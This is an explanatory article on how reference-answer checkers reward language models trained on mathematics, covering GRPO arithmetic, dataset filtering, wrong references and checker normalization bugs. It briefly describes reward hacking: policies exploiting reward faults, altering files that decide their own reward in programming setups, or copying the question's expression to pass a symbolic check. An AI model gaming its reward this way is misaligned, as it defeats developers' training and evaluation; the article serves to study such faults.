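# Reference-answer checkers as rewards for training language models on mathematics: how they err and how answers leak

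## How a reference answer becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models using rewards from an automatic check of each output. In mathematics, the check usually compares the model's final answer with a reference answer stored with the problem. The model writes out a solution, and a program extracts the final answer without checking the working. If the answer matches the reference, the training procedure makes that solution more probable.

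Developers use RLVR late in training, on a model that has already learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. The older method at this stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, takes its reward from a reward model, a second network trained to imitate people's preferences between outputs. RLVR replaces that network with a comparison to the reference answer. The comparison takes very little compute and needs no human raters, which explains much of its appeal. But it also provides very little feedback, since a solution may run to thousands of words and the reward reflects only whether its final answer matched.

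### One training step

Suppose the problem is to find the probability of exactly two heads in three tosses of a fair coin. The reference answer is 3/8. The model being trained, called the policy, receives the problem without the reference answer and samples a group of solutions, called rollouts. It draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random according to its own probabilities, so the rollouts differ. In this example, the model samples eight rollouts, of which two end in 3/8, three in 1/2, two in 1/4 and one in 2/3.

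The checker then finds the final answer in each rollout and compares it with the reference. Most checkers are ordinary programs (rule-based checkers); some are language models themselves (language-model verifiers). PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.llm.reward.math* is an example of a rule-based checker. Its function extracts the text between a pair of tags that the policy should put around its answer, and takes the reference from the last boxed expression in the stored solution. If Math-Verify, a library that tests whether two expressions are mathematically equal, is installed, the function uses it to compare the two answers. Otherwise it compares them as strings, after removing spaces, commas and some typesetting commands. A match earns a reward of 1.0, a wrong answer inside proper tags earns 0.1 for its format, and a rollout without a tagged answer earns 0.

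Apart from the format reward, a rollout gets 1 if its answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Two of the eight rollouts on the coin problem therefore get 1, and the other six get 0.

### From verdicts to an update

A reward of 1 on a problem that the policy always solves carries no news, while the same reward on a problem that it nearly always fails is worth a lot. The training rule therefore needs something to measure each reward against. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses the other rollouts for the same problem. DeepSeek-AI, a Chinese developer, trained its reasoning models with this rule and described the process in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report that made RLVR popular. If rollout $i$ earns the reward $r_i$, its advantage is

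$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. On the coin problem the mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The squared deviations from it add up to 1.5; dividing by eight gives 0.1875, whose square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. (Some software divides by seven instead of eight when it computes the standard deviation. The advantages then come to +1.62 and −0.54, and nothing else changes.)

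The sign of a rollout's advantage determines whether training raises or lowers the probability of its tokens, and the size determines how strongly. Here, training makes the tokens in the two correct rollouts more likely and those in the six wrong ones less likely. All tokens in a rollout share one advantage, so a mistake on the second page of a solution also lowers the probability of a correct first page. Clipping limits the update: once a rollout's probability has moved by more than a set proportion in the direction of its advantage, moving it further adds nothing to the training objective. A separate penalty, measured as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, discourages the policy from moving far from a reference copy of the model. Training then continues with the next batch of problems. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek-AI trained by reinforcement learning alone, each step used 32 questions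 with 16 rollouts each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps.

The formula gives the most weight to whichever verdict is rare in the group. If one rollout in eight is correct, it gets +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38. If seven are correct, they each get +0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the rewards, so a small reward like PyTorch's 0.1 can have as much effect as a full point. For example, if all eight answers are wrong and only one rollout omits its tags, that rollout gets −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38.

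If all eight rollouts earn the same reward, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so programmers add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker error, includes this constant in its version of the formula. With the constant, every advantage is zero. The policy therefore learns nothing from problems it always solves or never solves, and only the KL penalty still acts. The survey notes that groups with identical rewards are common even when the checker makes no mistakes, and that some training systems filter them out.

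How often a group contains both answers marked correct and answers marked incorrect depends on the difficulty of the problem. If a policy solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, a group of eight contains both with probability $1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$. That is about 90% at a success rate of 25%, about 34% at 95%, and about 8% at 1%. Sampling 16 rollouts instead of eight raises the last figure to about 15%, which is one reason to use larger groups. When every answer in a group should get the same verdict, a single wrong verdict produces an update where there should have been none.

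### Why developers chose rules

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in *Tülu 3*, an openly documented recipe for turning a raw language model into a useful assistant. RLVR was the recipe's last stage. They kept the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback, but replaced the reward model with a verification function that gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Under GRPO, using 10 instead of 1 would make no difference, because dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards cancels the scale. They used an older rule, proximal policy optimization, which trains a separate network to predict rewards. They describe RLVR as a simplified form of earlier methods and credit previous work with having done the same for mathematics alone.

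About half of their roughly 30,000 training prompts were mathematical. These came from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a collection of competition problems in subjects such as algebra and calculus. RLVR modestly improved their 8-billion-parameter model, from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH. The 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5% on GSM8K, where it had little room to improve. Lambert and colleagues also tried adding a reward model's scores to the verified reward, but the verified reward alone gave better results, and the combination looked noisier.

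*DeepSeek-R1* reported much larger effects. During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students in which each answer is a number. The finished DeepSeek-R1, which went through several further stages, scored 79.8% on the same problems and 97.3% on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH.

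For mathematics, programming and logic, DeepSeek-AI used only rule-based rewards. One was for the right answer, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training added a second, of equal weight, for putting the reasoning between the proper tags. The company says it avoided learned reward models for these tasks mainly because of reward hacking, in which a policy gains reward by exploiting faults in the reward instead of doing the task, and to a lesser extent because of the resources needed to retrain such models. It reports that when it trained a policy against a reward model for helpfulness, the reward went up while performance on Codeforces, a set of programming-contest problems, went down. In the final stage of DeepSeek-R1's training, it therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

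This is a good reason to distrust a learned measure of helpfulness, but a weaker reason to distrust a network trained to judge mathematical answers. The rules may also have faults of their own, and they limit the kinds of mathematics that can be rewarded. DeepSeek-AI's 26,000 mathematics questions all had a number, an expression or an equation as their answer. The company left out proofs because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct.

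### Counting a checker's mistakes

Researchers have found that checkers err often enough to matter, although many people had assumed that a rule-based reward would be hard to game, and some that exact matching could not be gamed at all. In an early measurement, *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular rule-based checkers on a strong model's answers, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the ground truth. When the checkers accepted an answer, they were right more than 99% of the time, but on average they accepted only 86% of the correct answers.

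Those two figures measure different things, as the table of counts below shows. The counts are invented to give rates close to those that Huang and colleagues found. They cover 1,000 answers, of which 400 are actually correct.

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 344 | 56 | 400 |
| Answer is wrong | 3 | 597 | 600 |
| Total | 347 | 653 | 1,000 |

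A false positive is a wrong answer that the checker accepts. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, here 3/600 or 0.5%. A false negative is a correct answer that the checker rejects. The false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects, here 56/400 or 14%. Recall is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, here 344/400 or 86%, so recall and the false-negative rate add up to 100%. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, here 344/347 or about 99%.

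Precision depends on the policy as well as the checker. If the same checker, with the same two error rates, grades 1,000 answers from a weak policy that gets only 50 right, it will accept 43 correct answers and, on average, 4.75 wrong ones, so its precision drops to about 90%. A precision measured on one model's answers therefore does not carry over to another model, or to the same model at a different point in training. Rejected answers can also be misread. About 9% of the 653 rejected answers in the table are correct, but the false-negative rate is 14% because it is a share of the correct answers, not of the rejected ones. A reader who confuses the two will overrate the checker.

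Evaluators use the same kind of verdict to compute test scores. The usual score is pass@1, the probability that one sampled solution is judged correct. Evaluators estimate it by averaging over many samples; *DeepSeek-R1* used 64 per problem on AIME. If the 1,000 answers in the table came from a test, pass@1 would be 34.7%, even though 40% of the answers were correct. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled solutions is judged correct. In the coin example, two of eight rollouts were right, so pass@1 is 25%. Of the 70 ways to pick four of the eight, 15 include neither correct rollout, so pass@4 is 55/70, or about 79%.

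One false positive makes a problem count as solved under pass@k, so even a low false-positive rate can substantially inflate the score when k is large. Suppose a model never solves a certain problem, and the checker has an independent 0.5% chance of accepting each wrong answer. At k = 64, the problem has about a 27% chance of counting as solved.

### Where errors get in

Errors can enter the loop at four points, and Gupta and Joshi identify much the same ones. The reference answer may be wrong. If someone had stored 1/2 for the coin problem, the three rollouts ending in 1/2 would be rewarded and training would make the two correct ones less likely, even though the checker worked as designed. A reference can also be incomplete, as when a problem has two valid answers and the dataset lists only one.

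Next, the checker extracts the answer from the rollout. If a rollout ends in 3/8 but omits the tags, PyTorch's function has nothing to compare. The function also reads only the first tagged answer, so a rollout that tags 1/2 and later corrects it to a tagged 3/8 still fails. Lambert and colleagues found that models tested on MATH often ignored the prescribed answer format, so the researchers began looking for the answer in three ways instead of one. This sometimes raised the same models' scores by up to 10 points.

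Without Math-Verify, PyTorch's function compares answers character by character, so neither "3/8" nor "0.375" matches the same fraction written in LaTeX. Rule-based checkers of mathematical answers mostly err this way, by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected form, whereas language-model verifiers more often accept wrong ones.

The last point of entry is the policy's access to things it should not be able to reach. In some training set-ups, mainly for programming, the policy can alter the files that decide its own reward. In mathematics, the more likely problem is that the model has already seen the answer, for instance because its earlier training text included the problem and its solution. If the model then gives the correct answer, 3/8, from memory, the verdict is accurate but the reward reinforces remembering. No audit that compares final answers with references will detect this.

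All of this assumes that the reward should depend on the final answer, which Gupta and Joshi point out is already a choice. Suppose a model is asked for the probability of exactly two heads in three fair coin tosses, and it reasons that three tosses have eight possible outcomes and there are three tosses, so the probability is 3/8. The answer is right, but the argument is invalid. The numerator should count the ways to place the single tail, which happens to equal the number of tosses. For exactly two heads in four tosses, the same argument gives 4/16, but the true value is 6/16. Accepting the 3/8 rollout is correct if the reward is meant for correct answers, but it is a false positive if the reward is meant for valid reasoning.

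DeepSeek-AI deliberately rewarded final answers and placed no constraint on the content of the reasoning, on the hypothesis that human-defined reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover. A checker's measured error rate depends on whether a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning counts as an error. Suppose that 50 of the 344 correct answers accepted in the table rested on faulty reasoning. If those counted as errors, the same checker would have 53 false positives instead of three, and its precision would be 85% instead of 99%.

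## Where reference answers come from and what happens when they are wrong

The large open training sets for mathematics take most of their problems from school exams, competitions and web forums, where people wrote them for other people and not for a checker. Building such a set therefore mostly means discarding problems. *BIG-MATH* (Albalak, Phung and colleagues, 2025) documents the steps for the set of the same name, which kept 204,112 of 643,374 problems and added 47,010 rewritten ones.

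### Collecting and filtering problems

Most of the pool came from NuminaMath, an earlier compilation. It supplied 276,554 problems from Chinese school exams, 150,563 from olympiads, and 153,314 machine-generated grade-school word problems known as Orca-Math.

NuminaMath stores worked solutions without separate answers, so Albalak and colleagues used the boxed expression in each solution as the reference answer and dropped problems whose solutions didn't contain exactly one. Such extraction can go wrong, and in Omni-MATH, a smaller set of olympiad problems, they found two problems whose stored solution was a message saying that there was no solution to extract. They also dropped 625 problems, 13% of another competition set, because the statements contained drawing code and a model would presumably need to see the picture. After these steps and a first removal of near-duplicates, 463,426 problems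 remained.

Further filters then removed 233,907 problems, mainly based on the type of answer required. Some problems matched several filters, so the counts below overlap.

| Filter | Problems matched | Reason for removal |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 117,018 | A guess is right 25–50% of the time |
| Several parts | 87,984 | No settled way to score a partly correct answer |
| Proof | 40,509 | No quick way to check a proof in ordinary language |
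| Same problem in other words or numbers | 27,952 | Training would repeat one type of problem |
| Yes/no | 5,375 | Easy to guess |
| True/false | 949 | Easy to guess |

The researchers filtered problems by answer type using both pattern matching and a prompt to Llama-3.1-70B, one of Meta's open models. After each round, they read 100 problems that the model had flagged and 100 that it had passed, and they revised the prompt until it caught more than 98% of the problems it was meant to flag. They preferred losing good problems to keeping bad ones. For example, pattern matching for multi-part questions flagged about 14,000 more Orca-Math problems than the language model did, and some of those probably had a single answer.

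The filters also change what mathematics the policy is trained on. They remove proofs altogether (30,357 of the problems that the proof filter matched came from olympiads), along with much geometry that depends on a diagram. Of 4,070 problems from American competitions, only 78 remained in their original form, largely because nearly three quarters were multiple choice. Olympiad problems fell from 23% of the pool to 17% of the finished set, even counting the rewritten ones, while Orca-Math's word problems rose from 24% to 33%.

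### Rewriting answers

Some problems can be kept by rewriting the question. Albalak and colleagues had Llama-3.1-405B turn multiple-choice questions into open ones and then check its own rewrites, including whether they had lost or added information. 88,983 passed this check. The researchers kept those that a Llama model solved at least once and that the 8-billion-parameter Llama did not solve every time, and the filters above then reduced these to 47,010.

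Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, went further and made every answer an integer. Their training set, DAPO-Math-17K, has about 17,000 problems. They reasoned that a rule can compare integers almost without error, whereas formulas are easy to parse incorrectly. When the original answer was a formula, they had a language model rewrite the question to ask for a sum of the numbers in that formula.

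In their worked example, the original question asks for the smallest possible $x$ given that $x^2 + y^2 - 22x - 16y + 113 = 0$, and the stored answer is $11 - 2\sqrt{6}$. The rewritten question adds that the answer has the form $k - m\sqrt{n}$, with integers $k$, $m$ and $n$, and asks for $k + m + n$. The new reference answer is $11 + 2 + 6 = 19$.

But the stored answer is wrong. Completing the squares gives $(x-11)^2 + (y-8)^2 = 72$, so the smallest $x$ is $11 - \sqrt{72}$, or $11 - 6\sqrt{2}$. By luck, 11 + 6 + 2 is also 19, so the integer reference is correct although it came from a wrong formula, and a rollout that makes the same mistake as the stored answer will earn full reward. The rewriting also makes the checker reject defensible answers. The question does not ask for the simplest form, and the same number can be written as $11 - 3\sqrt{8}$ or $11 - 1\sqrt{72}$, which give 22 and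 84.

One example doesn't show how common such cases are, and Yu and colleagues judged most of the rewritten problems satisfactory. Integer answers nearly eliminate parsing errors, but many different formulas have the same sum, and answers such as functions, intervals or lists of cases do not easily reduce to one integer.

### Selecting by pass rate

GRPO gets no training signal from a group of rollouts that all receive the same reward, so developers also select problems by pass rate, the share of sampled solutions that match the reference. Albalak and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter Llama had a pass rate below 20% on 36.5% of the problems in the finished set and above 80% on 28.6%. They suggest dropping the hardest problems when training small models and the easiest when training strong ones.

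Yu and colleagues instead select during training, discarding every group whose answers are all correct or all incorrect and sampling until mixed groups fill the batch. When they added this to their other changes, a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 42% to 50%.

Pass rates can also serve as a rough test of the references. For the sources without ready-made answers, Albalak and colleagues sampled 64 solutions per problem from the small Llama and, for part of the pool, five to eight from Llama-3.1-405B. They dropped a problem if no solution matched its stored answer. They acknowledge that this discards some very hard problems with correct references, and that a match may only mean that the stored answer is a common mistake. The filter will drop a problem if a typing error has turned its answer from 3/8 into 3/81, because no solution will match, but it will keep a problem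 whose stored answer is the mistake that models usually make. The experiments below suggest that the wrong references it keeps are more harmful than those it removes.

### What easily checked problems leave out

DeepScaleR is another open training set, with answers that are mostly plain numbers or simple expressions. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used it to test whether practice on such problems carries over to problems whose answers are hard to check. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B, a general model from Alibaba, on 5,000 problems from DeepScaleR. They trained another on 5,000 problems from Big-Math for which a rule-based checker had sometimes rejected correct answers. Both runs used the same rule-based checker. The researchers then tested the models on 250 problems with hard-to-check answers, using a language model as the grader.

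The copy trained on DeepScaleR scored 53.0%, and the copy trained on Big-Math scored 58.6%. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialized in mathematics, the scores were 55.8% and 62.7%. On ordinary tests, neither dataset was consistently better. The general model did about equally well on MATH after training on either one, while the specialized model did better on AMC, a set of American competition problems, after training on DeepScaleR (56.6%) than on Big-Math (48.2%).

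This is some evidence that training on easily checked problems leaves a gap, but the comparison favors Big-Math. Half of the 250 test problems come from Big-Math, though from a different part than the training problems. Xu and colleagues also chose the Big-Math training problems for difficulty and drew the DeepScaleR ones at random, so the difference in results may partly reflect harder training problems.

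### How often references are wrong

To see what training on false labels would do, Shao and colleagues used supposedly wrong answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave to DeepScaleR problems as references. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, read 20 of these answers and found that eight were correct.

They then checked the whole set. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each problem, Math-Verify compared the supposedly wrong answer with that list, and GPT-5 judged the ones that still looked wrong. Zhu and Kang read 100 of its judgments at a time and revised the prompt when they found errors. The last sample had no errors, which puts the judge's error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence.

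In all, they removed 16.4% of the answers labeled wrong. The original reference was incomplete for 9.0% of the set, and most of the other removed answers were correct but in a form the first checker did not recognize. The rate of incomplete references is probably lower in DeepScaleR as a whole, because the set contains only problems on which the model and the reference disagreed, and a bad reference makes disagreement more likely.

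Human-written labels can be far worse in other fields. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a training set for turning questions into database queries, and found errors in 372 of them (62%). One author proposed each correction and another verified it. Five models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher when trained on the corrected examples than when trained on the originals.

The reference answers in test sets also need checking. GSM8K-Platinum is a corrected edition of the GSM8K test, and in June 2026 the research institute Epoch AI revised FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard problems, to address errors in 42% of them. If 5% of a test's reference answers are wrong, a model that solves every problem correctly will score 95%, and a model can score higher only by giving some of the same wrong answers.

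### Why it matters which wrong answer is stored

A wrong reference affects training only through the rollouts that match it. If the stored answer to the coin problem is 5/7, for example, none of the eight rollouts matches it, so the policy loses a chance to improve but does not get worse.

If the stored answer is 1/2, the most common mistake, the three rollouts that give it each get an advantage of +1.29. The other five, including the two correct ones, each get −0.77. Training then reinforces an error the policy already tended to make, and the next group will probably contain more of it. If the stored answer is 2/3, the single rollout that gives it gets +2.65, so even a rarer mistake is strongly reinforced whenever it appears.

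An incomplete reference is only partly wrong. Suppose that a problem accepts either 12 or −12, but the dataset lists only 12. The checker correctly rewards rollouts ending in 12, but the policy also learns to avoid −12.

Zhu and Kang's main experiment tested the harmful case. They removed the correct labels, leaving 12,769 problems whose reference answers were all mistakes made by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They then trained the same model on these problems with GRPO, using 16 rollouts per problem and three passes through the data, and compared it with one trained on correct references. They evaluated both on MATH-500 and two years each of AIME and AMC, including contests held after the model's release.

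Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong references rose. The model ended 1.5 points below one trained on clean data when 10% of the references were wrong, and 9.8 points below when all were wrong. Shares of 20% to 30% measurably lowered accuracy, and the researchers found no safe level. With all references wrong, the loss was about nine points on MATH-500 and AMC and 10 to 11 on AIME. That model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. When allowed several attempts per problem, it scored up to 6.1 points below the untrained model.

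Meanwhile, the training reward averaged 149% more than on clean data, because the policy could reproduce its own mistakes much more easily than correct answers. A developer who watched only the reward would have preferred the bad dataset. Solutions also became shorter, with the average on AIME falling from 1,343 tokens to 932.

Changing the training algorithm did not make up for wrong reference answers. Zhu and Kang tried five variants of GRPO with half the references wrong, and all finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO trained on clean data. One variant corrects rewards for a known error rate, and they gave it the true rate. But it assumes that errors are random, and these errors depended on the answers the model tended to give. Gupta and Joshi use the same distinction to explain why other studies found that training still works when a large share of rewards are flipped at random.

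The experiment used one mathematical model and one source of wrong labels. No real training set consists entirely of the policy's own mistakes, so the 1.5-point loss with 10% wrong labels is the more useful figure for a realistic set.

Zhu and Kang also trained on random integers between 1 and 1,000 as references, and the result fits the coin example badly. Few rollouts should match such a label, so the model should have stayed roughly where it was, but it ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting level. Accidental matches are a likely cause. Many correct and incorrect answers are small integers, and when one rollout in 16 matches, it gets an advantage of +3.87. If nearly all other groups score zero, these accidental matches supply almost all of the training signal, and the run had no KL penalty to limit how far the policy moved. So an arbitrary reference is harmless only when no rollout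 matches it, and a few such references in a good dataset should matter much less than a dataset full of them.

### Taking the majority answer as the reference

Some researchers train without stored answers. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 solutions to each problem, took the most frequent answer as the reference, and rewarded solutions that agreed with it. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on the AIME 2024 problems, without the answers, its score on those same problems rose from 12.9% to 40.2%.

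At the start of that run, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Even when the reference is wrong, any wrong answer that differs from it correctly receives a reward of 0. This model's wrong answers varied widely, and its most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of the total. *TR-ICRL* (2026) reports a similar gap for another majority-vote method on AIME 2024, with 16.6% of labels and 71.7% of rewards correct.

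The 92% makes the method look better than it is, however. A correct label gives every rollout the right reward, so on the problems with wrong labels about 87% of rewards must have been right. Suppose that seven of 64 answers agree on one wrong number, which becomes the label, one answer is correct, and the other 56 are wrong in various ways. Then 56 of the 64 rewards, or 87.5%, are right. But only the seven rollouts with the wrong majority answer get a positive advantage, +2.85 each. The correct rollout gets −0.35, the same as the other 56.

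The gain must then come mainly from problems on which the majority was right. The final 40.2% is close to the initial 37% of correct labels, as one would expect if training mostly made the model give its most common answer more consistently. The model probably also learned more than this, since Zuo and colleagues found that the trained model's average score exceeded the original model's majority-vote score on every benchmark they compared.

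A wrong majority label is by definition the policy's most common mistake, the kind of reference that caused the damage in Zhu and Kang's experiment. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes of wrong labels. The sample may misrepresent what the model usually answers, or the model's usual answer may be wrong. More rollouts would fix only the first problem.

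In a longer run described by Gupta and Joshi, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within some 260 steps while the training reward kept rising. Average scores can hide lost abilities. According to the survey, three models in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) together lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained it on only 0.7%, while pass@1 stayed level or rose. In another study in the survey, obtaining true answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse, but only when the researchers chose those problems deliberately rather than at random.

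## How rule-based checkers compare answers and why they reject correct ones

A rule-based checker can fail to match a correct answer to the reference because people write the same answer in many ways. One half, for example, can appear as 1/2, 0.5, 50% or, in the typesetting language LaTeX, `\frac{1}{2}`. Programmers add rules for the differences they think of, but a correct answer in a form that no rule covers earns no reward.

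This section uses two checkers as examples, math_equal and Math-Verify. Developers have copied the function math_equal from project to project for years. inclusionAI, which publishes the training framework AReaL, credits most of the logic in its copy to the code released with MATH, and other parts to projects such as ToRA and DeepSeek-Math. The copies differ in details, and this section describes a short, common version. Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, introduced the newer Math-Verify in early 2025 after users complained about the mathematics scores on its public ranking of open models.

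### Finding the final answer

The old checker behind that ranking looked for one fixed sentence, "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists solutions that failed because they ended differently. One ended with "So it's" and then 1/9, and another ended with "Concluding he has" and then five cars, with the 5 in a box. The checker extracted no answer from either. Replacing it with Math-Verify raised the scores of 3,751 models by 4.66 points on average, although some of the gain came from fixes to the steps after extraction.

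More tolerant checkers try several patterns in turn, typically a boxed expression, then a phrase such as "the answer is", then the last number in the text. Each fallback finds some answers that the earlier patterns miss, but misreads others. If a rollout on the coin problem has no box and ends "so the probability is 3/8", its last number is 8; if it ends "3/8 for the 3 tosses", its last number is 3. Developers can avoid such misreadings by accepting only boxed answers, as ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils* does in its simplified version of the code that evaluates Qwen2.5-Math, but then a solution without a box gets 0 however good it is.

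A checker also needs a rule for choosing among several candidate answers in a rollout. PyTorch's function takes the first tagged answer, so it misses later corrections. Many checkers that look for boxed answers take the last one. But if an equation has the solutions 2 and 5 and the rollout boxes each separately, the last box contains only one of them.

### Cleaning up the text

The checker then edits both strings to remove differences that have no mathematical meaning, a step called normalization. It typically deletes dollar signs, spaces and bracket-sizing commands, and replaces variants of the fraction command with the standard one.

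Checkers also have to remove units, since a reference may be "18.8" and an answer "18.8°". AReaL's checker (Ant Group, 2025) has a long list of unit words, taken mainly from a set of word problems. The list includes "mph", "mile" and "degree", as well as "monkey", presumably because a problem counted monkeys. Deleting units makes "5 miles" match "5", but if the checker deletes them from both strings, "5 ft" also matches "5 miles".

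Normalization can go too far in other ways. Before comparing two strings, math_equal deletes every brace and parenthesis. This correctly makes `x^{2}` match `x^2`, but it also makes 2(x + 1) match 2x + 1 when the spacing is the same. In LaTeX, 1/12 is `\frac{1}{12}` and 11/2 is `\frac{11}{2}`. Without braces, both become `\frac112`, so the function accepts 11/2 when the correct answer is 1/12. Such false matches must be rare, because rule-based checkers accept very few wrong answers in practice.

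### Comparing numbers

If both strings are plain numbers once their commas are gone, math_equal compares them as numbers. It accepts an answer $a$ for a reference $b$ if

$$|a - b| \le 0.0001 \times \max(|a|, |b|).$$

This relative tolerance lets rounded answers through. For a stored answer of 85.714, the function allows an error of about 0.0086, so 85.71 passes.

But the allowed error grows with the size of the numbers. An answer that is off by one passes whenever the larger of the two numbers is at least 1/0.0001 = 10,000. For a reference of 10,000, the answer 10,001 passes because the allowed error is 1.0001. For a reference of 1,000, the answer 1,001 fails because the allowed error is about 0.1. When the reference is a million, any answer within 100 of it passes, even in a counting problem, where only the exact number is correct.

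With a smaller relative tolerance, off-by-one errors still pass, but only for larger numbers. The evaluator in HKUST-NLP's *(Math) Evalution* has a default relative tolerance of one part in a billion, so these errors pass only from about a billion upward, but 85.71 no longer matches 85.714. CAMEL-AI's wrapper around Math-Verify instead rounds to six decimal places by default, according to *camel.verifiers.math verifier*. With this rounding, 10,001 doesn't match 10,000, and 0.333333 matches 1/3 but 0.3333 doesn't.

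To allow for missing percent signs, math_equal also compares the answer with the reference divided by 100 and multiplied by 100. An answer of 37.5 therefore matches a reference of 0.375, but 500 also matches 5. This rule can compensate for an error caused by deleting commas. An answer of "3,14", with the comma that many Europeans use as a decimal point, becomes 314, which matches a reference of 3.14 only because it is 100 times as large. Deleting commas can also make a wrong answer pass. A reference of "1,3", meaning the two solutions 1 and 3, becomes 13, so an answer of 13 matches it.

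### Comparing expressions

When at least one string is not a plain number and the strings don't match, math_equal passes both to SymPy, a computer algebra library. SymPy parses each string into an expression, subtracts one from the other and simplifies the result. If the result is zero, math_equal accepts the answer. If not, it computes both values numerically and accepts a relative difference of up to 0.001, which is ten times the tolerance for plain numbers.

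Because of the two tolerances, math_equal can accept one form of an answer and reject another. Xu and colleagues give the example of a problem that asks how long two workers need to finish a job together if one needs 12 days alone and the other needs 14. The exact answer is 84/13, or 6.4615… days, and the stored answer is 6.46. Once normalization has removed the unit, math_equal accepts 84/13 because it applies the looser tolerance to the fraction, but rejects 6.4615 because it applies the stricter one to a plain number.

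The table follows five pairs through the function. The first four answers are correct and the last is wrong.

| Reference | Answer | As numbers | As text | As expressions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\frac{1}{2}$ | 0.5 | Skipped | No match | Difference is zero | Accept |
| $(1, \frac{9}{2})$ | (1.0, 4.5) | Skipped | Both elements match | Not reached | Accept |
| $(-\infty, -5)$ | $k < -5$ | Skipped | No match | Subtraction fails | Reject |
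| $\frac{\pi}{4}$ | 45° | Skipped | No match | Values differ | Reject |
| 10,000 | 10,001 | Within tolerance | Not reached | Not reached | Accept |

In the second pair, the function splits both answers at the comma and compares 1 with 1.0 and 9/2 with 4.5. It does this only if both strings begin and end with brackets, so a stray dollar sign or a sizing command before the bracket prevents it. *MARIO Eval* (Zhang, Li and Fan, 2024) found that two older checkers, those released with MATH and ToRA, rejected this pair, in which the reference had sizing commands and the answer had dollar signs.

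The third pair fails because one answer is an interval and the other is an inequality. SymPy can't subtract one from the other, and math_equal has no rule for converting between them. Zhang and colleagues therefore built a checker that first identifies the reference's type, such as a number, a set, an interval or a matrix, and then applies a comparison written for that type. On one model's answers to the 5,000 MATH test problems, its verdicts agreed with human ones 97.2% of the time, compared with 92.5% for MATH's own checker, 86.5% for DeepSeek-Math's and 86.1% for ToRA's. However, the text of an answer doesn't always determine its type, since "(1, 2)" may be a point or an open interval.

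Math-Verify also builds typed objects, turning a union of intervals into a set and numbers in brackets into a matrix. It accepts "k = 1" for 1. In one example from its documentation, $\{1,3\} \cup \{2,4\}$ matches $\{1,2,3,4\}$. According to a comment there, the order of the two arguments matters, so a programmer who swaps the reference and the answer may get a different verdict. The result can also depend on the installed version of ANTLR, the tool that generates the LaTeX parser. In instructions reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, the developers recommend always specifying that version.

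Judging the fourth pair requires information that neither string contains. Whether 45° is an acceptable way to write π/4 depends on whether the question asks for an angle, and most rule-based checkers don't use the question. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the later version of the *Pitfalls* study, lists this pair among the correct answers that a rule-based checker rejected. In another rejected pair, the reference was $C_n^4$, the number of ways to choose four things from $n$, and the answer was $\frac{n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)}{24}$. The two are equal, but a general LaTeX parser will probably read $C_n^4$ as the variable $C_n$ raised to the fourth power.

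Symbolic comparison can also accept wrong answers. One MATH problem asks for the complete factorization of $36 - 4x^2$. The reference is $4(3-x)(3+x)$, and a model answered $-4(x-3)(x+3)$, which is also correct. MATH's and ToRA's checkers rejected it. A checker that subtracts the answer from the reference and tests whether the result simplifies to zero accepts it. But that checker also accepts $36 - 4x^2$, so a model could earn full reward by copying the expression from the question.

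### Time limits and crashes

SymPy can take a very long time to simplify an expression, so checkers need a time limit. math_equal has an optional limit of one second and counts a comparison that runs over as a mismatch. According to the *math rubric* page of its documentation, Prime Intellect's library of training environments returns a reward of 0 when a check takes more than five seconds. CAMEL-AI's wrapper allows 30 seconds. The same correct answer can therefore earn 1 in one framework and 0 in another, and in principle a busy machine could slow a check enough to turn a 1 into a 0.

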